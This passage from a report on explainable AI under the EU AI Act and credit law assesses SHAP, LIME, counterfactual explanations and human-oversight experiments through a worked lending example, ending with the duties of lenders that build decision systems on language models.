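Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which no technique in the table can provide. Whether the loan officer looked at other evidence, or was free to override the score, is a fact about the lender's organisation, so the lender has to record it separately.

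Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to quantify how well explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. From 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, they kept the ten methods that at least ten surveys cited. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations include only inputs that matter, whether similar people get similar explanations, and how short the explanations are. They then weighted the ratings by what they took each article to require, and excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that explain only single decisions when the law calls for general documentation.

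| | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules that are enough to determine the decision in most similar cases. RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to extract rules from a model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one input varies. LIME is not in the table because it did poorly on almost every property, and its ratings give it a score of 0.40 for Article 86.

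The scores are less precise than they look. ChatGPT-4o drafted the ratings and the three researchers then changed all of them after reviewing the literature, so the numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements of a real system. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. They checked that the rankings hold when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which matter more in close cases. For example, DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, ties with RuleSHAP at 0.67 for Article 86, but it would score 0.71 and come second if its stability rating were 2 instead of 1.

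The seven properties also leave out whether an explanation tells people what would have changed the result, which is the one kind of content that the CJEU suggested might be enough. SHAP's first place for Article 86 is therefore weak evidence that a court would accept a list of Shapley values from the lender. The scores are more useful for ruling methods out, since a provider that relied on LIME alone would have to answer some well-known objections.

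### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski argues that none of these techniques gives applicants what they need. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrived at a conclusion from the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give reasons for her decision, not to disclose which neurons fired while she made it. In his view, explanation techniques supply something closer to a record of neural activity than to reasons. He calls compliance based on them alone a "regulatory fiction" and wants lenders instead to justify their decisions by connecting the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual rules.

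In the example, a Shapley value would show the applicant that short tenure lowered her score by six points. A lender justifying its use of tenure would say that borrowers with less than two years in a job defaulted more often, and that this makes tenure relevant to a loan of this size. She could dispute this under the Consumer Credit Directive, which limits creditworthiness assessments to financial and economic information that is relevant, necessary and proportionate. She could reply that her short tenure reflects how local employers treat members of group B more than it reflects anything about her. She would have much less to dispute if she received only the Shapley value.

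The European consumer organisation BEUC also insists, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Górski credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions. In 2023 the authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a customer why its software had rejected his credit card application, even though he had a good credit record and a regular high income. The bank had given him only general information about its scoring.

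A lender can write a good justification without looking at the model. Suppose the scorecard were a complex model whose output depended mostly on postal code and hardly at all on tenure. A paragraph defending the use of tenure would be reasonable and easy to understand, but it would give a false reason for the refusal. The CJEU rules this out by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The lender therefore needs a technical explanation first, to establish which inputs it has to justify.

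How much justification a lender owes depends on the law. An American lender need only name a factor, such as "length of employment". The Consumer Credit Directive lets the applicant ask for a review, so it makes little sense to give her the factor without the reason for using it. Górski suggests that language models could turn technical output into a justification, with logical rules to keep them from inventing facts. A lender that does this would have to check each letter against the credit model's calculation, since applicants find a well-written letter harder to doubt.

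## Do explanation techniques report what the model actually does?

The Shapley values in the two-input example, +30 for income and 0 for debt, came from comparing the applicant with all other applicants. Suppose she wants a larger loan, for which the lender requires a score of 82. The lender refuses her because she scored 80. To explain the refusal, it recalculates the values with the same model and application, but compares her only with people it approved for that loan.

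| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, nothing known about her | 50 | 85 |
| Average score with her income | 70 | 75 |
| Average score with her debt | 40 | 90 |
| Score with both | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value of income | +30 | −10 |
| Shapley value of debt | 0 | +5 |

Income now gets −10 (75 − 85 or 80 − 90) and debt gets +5 (90 − 85 or 80 − 75), whichever input the method fixes first. The lender could tell her that her income was the only point in her favour or the only point against her. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, presumably because she earns more than most applicants but less than most people who get the larger loan. If the lender compared her with all applicants, it would have no reason to give in the refusal letter, because neither input would count against her.

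The law does not specify which comparison is right. The official commentary on Regulation B gives both kinds as examples and, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, requires no single method for selecting reasons. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but the model used no comparison group. It computed a score of 80 from an income and a debt, and the lender chose the group afterwards. Approved applicants seem the more natural group for explaining a refusal, since the refused applicant wants to know why she is not among them, but a lender that used the other group would not obviously be breaking a rule.

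Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. For Sovrano and colleagues, a faithful explanation includes only inputs that influence the output, omits only those that don't, and covers the model's full rationale. The American commentary similarly requires that reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored" and that the lender not leave out a principal one. But no measure of these properties works for every explanation method, so Sovrano and colleagues had to rely on expert ratings. A complex model also lacks the list of points that lets anyone check an explanation of a scorecard.

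### Different methods, different reasons

Changing the method can change the explanation, just as changing the comparison group can. For the scorecard applicant with 64 points, SHAP attributed the largest shortfall to job tenure, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood assigned tenure no effect. Both results are again correct, because her tenure is well below average but another month would not raise her score.

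In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One interviewee had seen one method show a bankruptcy counting towards a loan denial while another showed it counting against the denial.

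The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models for four data sets. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The COMPAS court data have only seven inputs, but for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit data set with 20 inputs, and tended to grow with the complexity of the model. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a picture in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90).

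Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These figures don't show how often an explanation is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Nearly all the interviewees said that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. A refusal letter gives a method's result without explaining what the method measured, so an applicant cannot tell whether "time in job" means that she is below average or that waiting would help.

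*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how developers can reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing how they train the model. This might spare a compliance team from having to explain conflicting results, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Different runs, different neighbours

LIME and SHAP both rely on random samples, so their results can also vary from one run to the next. Suppose the true values are −6 for tenure and −4 for missed payments, and the software estimates each with a standard error of 1.5 points. About one run in six would then rank missed payments above tenure. Fixing the random seed would make every run give the same ranking, but that ranking could be wrong. More computing time can largely remove this kind of instability. Taking 100 times as many samples would cut the standard error to 0.15, and the ranking would almost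 never change.

It is harder to stop explanations from varying between similar people. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) reports, citing earlier experiments, that tiny changes to an input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues compared a heart disease model's explanations for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The Shapley value of age was positive for some and negative for others, even among patients of almost the same age.

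More samples would not help here, because the values may be accurate. If a model treats near-identical patients differently, its explanations will differ too. A developer who compares those explanations can find the fault in the model, but a doctor who sees only one patient's value would have no sign of it.

### What a Shapley value cannot tell an applicant

A refused applicant often wants to know whether a particular change, such as earning more, would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot answer this reliably. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects, the value assigned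 to each input depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is used mainly with neural networks.

The theorem also assumes that the comparison group includes people whose value for the input lies outside the small range the applicant is asking about. It further assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave differently near her than further away, as most neural networks can.

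A model with income as its only input shows why these assumptions matter. With one input, completeness makes the Shapley value equal to the person's score minus the average score. Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month, her score is 66 and the average is 60. Near €2,000, each extra €100 adds a point in one model and subtracts a point in another. Both models give her 66, and a developer can make both average 60 by adjusting the scores of people who earn far more or far less. Income's Shapley value is then +6 in both, so she cannot learn from it whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

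Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a statistical test. For any rule that answers it from the attribution alone,

P(answers yes when yes is true) + P(answers no when no is true) ≤ 1

where each probability is the lowest over all the models in question. Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

This result covers the worst case and does not show that Shapley values are usually misleading. A model trained on real loans might be far from the worst case. The result also does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

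Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, using five tabular data sets (one on credit approval) and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and took 20 test cases. For each input, they tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising or lowering it, within 10% of its range, would increase the model's output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

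The experiments covered only neural networks, mostly small ones, whereas many credit models consist of decision trees. Still, LIME did better than SHAP in them, which reverses the ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, where SHAP came first and LIME did badly on almost everything. A provider that chose SHAP for its high rating and then used it to advise applicants could be using the wrong tool.

A simpler way to answer the applicant is to change her income in the application and run the model again. This gives an exact answer for one specified change. Searching for any small change that matters takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change too steeply. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A credit model can do that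 many runs in seconds.

### When is an explanation informative?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a recipient can learn from an explanation. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other people that the score alone would not. This is a weak requirement, but many common explanations don't meet it when the model may be arbitrarily complex.

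For example, Shapley values are uninformative in this sense if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Her Shapley values depend only on the average score and on the scores of records that exactly match hers on at least one feature, such as income to the cent. A deep enough tree can separate those records into tiny branches and score everyone else in any way at all. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to do this (a tree six levels deep has at most 64 end points), so the same Shapley values become informative.

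Counterfactual explanations follow a similar pattern, except that a provably nearest counterfactual is informative even for complex models, because it guarantees that no smaller change would have led to approval. The usual software searches by trial and error, so it cannot give that guarantee.

Whether an explanation is informative depends partly on what else the recipient knows about the model. Telling them how complex the model is, or how much explanations vary among similar people, can change whether the same explanation is informative.

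Besides the explanation card for loan applicants, Günther and colleagues designed one for doctors who see Shapley values. In one example, the Shapley values for age rose steadily with age among similar patients, which suggests that being older raises the predicted risk. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The Shapley values of other inputs also depended on age, and their changes outweighed the rise in the value for age. The card plots the Shapley values together with the range of changes in the model's prediction when age varies. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to read the Shapley values as the effect of age.

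Shapley values also give a way to check how far a model is from adding up a separate effect for each input. A lender can take a group of similar applicants and measure how much each input's Shapley value varies among those with the same value for that input. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, a model that adds up one curve per input reproduces the scores with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With four inputs and a variance of 0.25, the typical error is at most two points. A lender that found this could reasonably use Shapley values to describe how its model treats such applicants, within that margin.

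### When the lender has something to hide

A lender could also deliberately use explanations to hide discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. Both methods run the model on artificial records, where it can behave differently than it does on real applicants. A bias test based on decisions about real applicants, like the lender's trial, would still show the gap between groups.

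Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations can fail without any such trick. People ask for reasons so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and only true reasons serve those purposes. A bank that expects a challenge has no incentive to supply material for one. (When a developer is debugging its own model, by contrast, everyone involved wants the most revealing explanation.)

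They then argue that a complex model has no single true reason for its output, so nobody can check the bank's explanation against one. A tester can reject explanations that don't depend on the model at all, but has no basis for choosing between two reasonable ones. The bank controls everything the explanation depends on, including the method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, so it can pick the explanation that suits it without lying.

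Their experiments support this part of the argument. With a common type of model on German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one type of model also worked for another type that had made the same decision. On a diabetes data set, linear regression and a random forest performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different reasons for the two models' matching predictions. A bank could therefore change the reasons it gives for a decision by switching to an equally good model.

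To check the explanations, an examiner must be able to run the model. But then she can test the model directly for discrimination and no longer needs the explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for the law's purposes when the two sides have opposing interests.

The argument is most convincing for feature attributions. Counterfactuals are easier to check, because running the model once shows whether a statement such as "with an income of €2,500 you would have been approved" is true. The bank can still choose which of the 100 true statements to send, but it risks discovery if it invents one. The step about inspection also fits authorities better than applicants. An authority that can run the model may not need the bank's explanation, but the applicant cannot run it, and a finding that the model treats groups equally would not tell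 her why she was refused. A lender's interests are also not always opposed to hers, since it wants people who can repay to return with a better application.

### Tests on credit models

Most of this evidence comes from small public data sets. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study carried out with the American non-profit FinRegLab, is the most relevant test for lending. The study applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to a range of credit models built for the project. Among other things, it checked whether different tools gave consistent information when used to answer the same question about the same model. This is a fairer test than comparing LIME and SHAP when they are used to answer different questions.

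FinRegLab's *Explainability and fairness in machine learning for credit underwriting* is favourable but cautious overall, reporting that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use. This gives lenders a reason to keep testing such tools, but it does not prove that a particular lender's tool is faithful to its model, particularly as consistency between tools is weaker evidence than a check against the model.

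In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a circular that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough for Regulation B. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recounts this warning and notes that other analysts thought many of these techniques could comply. The Bureau withdrew the circular in 2025. Lenders must still give the actual reasons for their decisions, but they now have less official guidance on whether a technique meets that requirement.

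### What a readable model costs

Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. A separate explanation that differs from the model must be wrong for some people, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong. Whether a lender should use an interpretable model depends on how much accuracy the lender would give up.

In three well-known cases, interpretable models lost little or no accuracy. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition using records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. Rudin's team reported that its interpretable model came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of the best complex models. In a 2015 study of pneumonia patients, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that an additive model with a few interactions predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, with an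 AUC of 0.86 against 0.85. In the additive model, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care. Doctors could see this and correct it before anyone relied on the model. And in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65% with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

The loss may not always be as small as in these examples. FICO's data had 23 inputs that already summarised each person's credit history, and this kind of preparation lets a simple model do well. A lender with thousands of raw transactions might lose more. Leonelli also points out that a decision tree cannot replace a language model.

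One percentage point of accuracy also matters in lending. Among the lender's 2,000 trial applicants, it means 20 more mistakes. If half were approvals of applicants who defaulted, costing €500 each, and half were refusals of applicants who would have repaid, costing €214 each, the lender would lose about €7,100, or 4% of its €181,000 profit. Some lenders would accept that loss to give accurate reasons, but others would do so only if a regulator made them.

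Some disputes remain even with an interpretable model, since the main reason for a refusal under the scorecard also depended on which group the applicant was compared with. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this.

### Choosing the method in advance

Several of these failures are possible because the lender can choose how to explain a decision after seeing the result. It could instead fix and record the explanation method and its settings, the comparison group, the number of samples and the rule for choosing among counterfactuals before scoring anyone. The draft bias standard requires something similar for tolerances.

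This would stop the lender from choosing the more convenient comparison for each applicant, such as comparing one with everyone and the next with approved borrowers. It would also stop the lender from choosing the explanation it prefers when methods conflict, and with enough samples it would remove most of the variation between runs. An authority could repeat the calculation and check that the lender had followed its own rule.

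Even if the lender has to fix the rule in advance, it can still choose one that suits its own interests. Suppose it wants to avoid mentioning job tenure, because tenure is a proxy for ethnic origin. It could choose a comparison group in which most people also have short tenure, use that group for every applicant, and seldom have to list tenure as a reason. An authority would have to ask why the lender chose that group, and recalculate a sample of explanations with a different one.

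Choosing the explanation method in advance would not fix other failures. A Shapley value would not show whether a pay rise would help an applicant, so the lender should run the model with the higher income before advising her. If the model treats near-identical people differently, a fixed method will report the differences consistently without making them more reasonable. If someone built the model to look harmless under SHAP, committing to SHAP in advance would only help hide the discrimination. To find it, an authority would need the model's decisions on real applicants, together with their ethnic origin.

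## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model's calculation accurately and still be useless to the person who reads it. Loan officers and applicants also need explanations for different purposes. Under the law, officers are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and applicants should be able to understand a refusal, contest it or get a better result next time.

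### Catching a biased model

Article 14 of the AI Act warns overseers about automation bias. Explanations ought to reduce it, because someone who sees that a model relied on something irrelevant has a reason to ignore its output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge the likely causes. For most patients the clinicians also saw a model's prediction, and about half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

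| Change from a baseline accuracy of 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from biased models by about two points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the damage. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognize the bias from this, a clinician had to work out that bone density reflects age and that the model was therefore guessing from age.

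Practice may not be enough either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory model

A list of reasons for a credit score is easier to read than a heatmap, so loan officers might do better than the clinicians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in a situation close to theirs. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of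 a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

One group made decisions without a model's recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the recommendation, for example with two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman. The researchers also told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

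The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, and the generic model reversed the gender bias, so that those who used it favoured men.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute their results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model, rather than to automation bias. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this limited reliance on the model was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias, so an authority should not treat frequent overrides as proof that oversight is working. Everyone who saw recommendations also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. However, a visible minus sign beside "female"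 did not stop professionals from discriminating.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override a model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring final decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own biases. The lender could, for example, require its officers to ask for more evidence whenever short job tenure is the main reason for a refusal, which is easier to follow than a general instruction to watch for bias.

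### Little gain over the score alone

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, which would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of people who had only the advice. In the most carefully conducted experiments, the gain from explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in the weakest it was 0.28. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others, and counterfactuals had an estimated effect of −0.02.

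*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study that fits this pattern, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which regions influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

Some of the positive results are weaker than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a trial in which explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct. Anyone who always followed it would have got a perfect score, so the trial does not show whether the explanations improved people's judgement or only made them agree more often.

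Averages can also hide conditions under which explanations work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. The review compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, and it tended to do better only where people alone outperformed the AI. This is awkward for Article 14. A lender usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, so staff review of its predictions may lower accuracy on average even if it catches some serious mistakes.

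Berger and colleagues found that feedback might change this. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also saw the right answer after each case, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval for that figure includes zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the difference in results.

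Officers get little of this feedback in ordinary lending, but the lender's trial could provide it. They could practise on the 2,000 applicants. For each one, they would see the score and explanation, make a decision, and then find out whether the person repaid.

### Explanations that tell people something new

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because people had already taken into account almost everything the explanations contained.

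Showing people similar past cases is one way to give them new information. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study, using census records and texts, in which similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance. On the census records, people who saw which inputs mattered did worse than the control group. Haag's pooled estimate for examples is small and not statistically significant, so the design is promising but unproven. A loan officer would see a few earlier borrowers with similar applications and whether each one repaid, which a list of Shapley values does not show.

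Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that written explanations from a language model worked best for logical reasoning, but that no form of support was best for every task. A plausible reason is that explanations help mainly when they let people verify an answer, as Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023. A reader can check the steps of a logical argument, but a loan officer cannot check a prediction that someone will default next year, even with a good explanation.

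### What applicants understand, and what they think is fair

Counterfactual explanations work better when the aim is understanding. The medical imaging review describes a study in which 118 people without expert knowledge each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, altered so that the model would classify them differently, produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or another highlighting method.

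Asking people whether they understand is a weak test because they may be wrong. *Transferable XAI* (2026) instead had participants estimate a system's output for new cases and recall the factors behind it. Those who had seen explanations made more accurate estimates. The lender could test its letters the same way, by asking readers whether another three months in the job would have changed the decision.

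Other studies measure whether explanations make decisions seem fair. In 2022, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues showed people automated loan decisions and found that the amount of information affected whether they thought the explanation adequate. People who thought it adequate also tended to trust the system more. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles, but a refused applicant normally sees only one. These results are useful for writing clearer letters, but they are poor evidence of compliance, because a lender could make an unfair refusal seem fairer just by saying more about it.

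An applicant who wants to contest a decision may need different information from one who wants to change it. A letter that only advises the scorecard applicant to earn more leaves out her missed payment, which is the first thing she should dispute if her bank caused it by mistake. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Timo Freiesleben and colleagues as showing that explanations of this kind are insufficient for contesting a decision.

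### True advice that fails

The applicant with 64 points on the lender's scorecard earns €2,000 a month, and the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with €2,500. If she can't get a 25% pay rise, that explanation is useless to her.

Suppose the letter also mentions the other option, just over two years in her job. Fourteen months later, after 22 months in that job, she moves to one that pays €2,300. The extra income adds four points, but her tenure restarts from zero, so she scores 68 and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed a little over two months longer, she would have scored 76. Both statements in the letter are true, but it does not warn her that acting on one could undo her progress towards the other.

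Advice can also stop working when the lender updates its model. An income of €2,500 would bring her to 71, one point above what she needs. If a new version of the scorecard gives that income 23 points instead of 25, she gets 69, which is too low. The tenure option could lose six points and still work. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves more generally, under simplified assumptions, that the smaller the recommended change, the more likely a model update is to invalidate it. Since counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that works, they tend to select advice that an update is likely to invalidate.

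In the same paper, researchers measured how often this happens. When they retrained models on a corrected version of a German credit data set, between 0% and 37% of standard counterfactuals stopped working, depending on the type of model. On American bail records from 1978 and 1980, the range was 0.1% to 98%, even among models that were at least 94% accurate in both years. A lender therefore cannot infer from its model's accuracy that its advice will still work after the model is retrained.

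Advice can fail even if the model stays the same, as in the earlier example of the applicant who saved for two years before reapplying. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) simulated such delays and found that advice failed more often when trends in the data were stronger, including advice from methods designed to withstand other kinds of uncertainty. The paper proposes choosing advice that should work by the time the person has carried it out, but this needs a good forecast of how applicants' circumstances will change.

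Advice on how to reverse a decision can stop working once people follow it. Suppose people with savings accounts have repaid more often because careful people tend to open them. If the lender advises every rejected applicant to open one, having an account will no longer distinguish careful borrowers from others, and the next model will give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated this effect with college admissions data. After the model was refitted, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. The simulation made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

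In the same simulations, advice to change a cause of success remained useful. This gives the lender a reason to recommend steps such as paying off debts, which leaves a borrower with more money for repayments. The lender would still have to establish which inputs are causes and which are only signs, and it can seldom do this from repayment records alone. It could protect applicants more simply by guaranteeing the advice for a fixed period and using the old model to score those who return. The lender would then bear the cost of honouring outdated advice.

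### How a provider could test its explanations

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, recommends judging explanation techniques partly by how well they reduce the specific risk in each area of use. For loan officers, the risk is that they approve the model's mistakes. A test therefore has to include mistakes, and compare officers who see only the score with officers who also see the explanation. The lender could use its trial applicants, for whom the model was right 86.5% of the time. The results might look like this:

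| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees when the model is right | 90% | 96% |
| Officer overrules the model when it is wrong | 30% | 20% |
| Correct decisions overall | 81.9% | 85.7% |

The explanation raises overall accuracy by almost four points, but only because officers agree with the model more often. They catch fewer of its mistakes, and the model would have done better alone. A provider that reported only the bottom row could present this as a success. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) similarly notes that counting how often people accept advice, as some studies do, does not measure performance.

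In such a test, reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 20% takes about 290 reviews of wrong decisions in each group, or about 2,150 reviews if mistakes are as rare as in the trial. The lender could include more mistakes to save time, but officers who notice that the model is often wrong will be more suspicious than they would be at work. The lender should report the results separately for groups A and B, because officers might correct wrong refusals more often in one group than in the other.

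Showing that officers understand the model would not be enough. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model with all its weights, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, could predict its output better than others could. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, the task that matters most for oversight, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

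To test its explanations for applicants, the lender could check whether readers of its letters can predict how a change would affect the decision, and whether they notice an error planted in the data. It could also track applicants who reapply. If 100 applicants followed their letters' advice and the lender approved only 60, the advice failed the other 40, even if every letter had described the old model correctly.

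## Do the methods carry over to systems built on language models?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a system built on a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots. The lender's software sends the model written instructions and the whole application, including the applicant's letter explaining any missed payments. The model returns "approve" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. An employer could screen CVs in much the same way.

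Fairness metrics still work as long as the model's reply contains a clear decision. The lender can run the new system on its 2,000 trial applicants, whose repayments it knows, and count approvals and mistakes in each group. Mitigation is harder because the lender no longer has the training records needed for reweighing or the numerical score needed for group thresholds. Robustness certificates are also difficult because it is hard to define every way of rewording a letter without changing its meaning.

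The lender also has to test its own instructions. Suppose it words the same instruction in five ways and runs all 2,000 applications with each. Accuracy might be close to 86% every time, even though 240 applicants (12%) are approved with some versions and refused with others, so the decision depends on an engineer's choice of words. Answers can also vary when the instructions are identical, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The lender can often reduce this randomness, but some variation may remain. A careful lender would run each application several times and send any with inconsistent results to a loan officer.

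### Who is responsible for which part

The lender did not train the language model and cannot inspect its training text. It is still the system's provider, so Articles 8 to 15 apply to the whole system, including the model it bought. An employer can also become a provider without intending to, because Article 25 assigns that role to a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

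The model's maker has different duties under Chapter V of the Act. It must document the model's capabilities and limits for firms that build on it, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society. None of these duties requires the maker to show that its model treats loan applicants fairly.

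Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, argue that a firm building on someone else's model should document only the layers it controls. For the lender, the division would look like this:

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What the lender documents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The maker | That the maker's training summary exists |
| Examples used to adapt the model to lending | The lender | Where they came from, who labelled them and how it filtered them |
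| Documents the system looks up for each case | The lender | Which version the system used for each decision |

This seems a fair reading of the Act, but a summary of training content does not show how the model treats group B, so the lender must test decisions to learn this. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which suppliers promise the information and technical access the provider needs, but a small lender will have little power to negotiate one with a large AI company.

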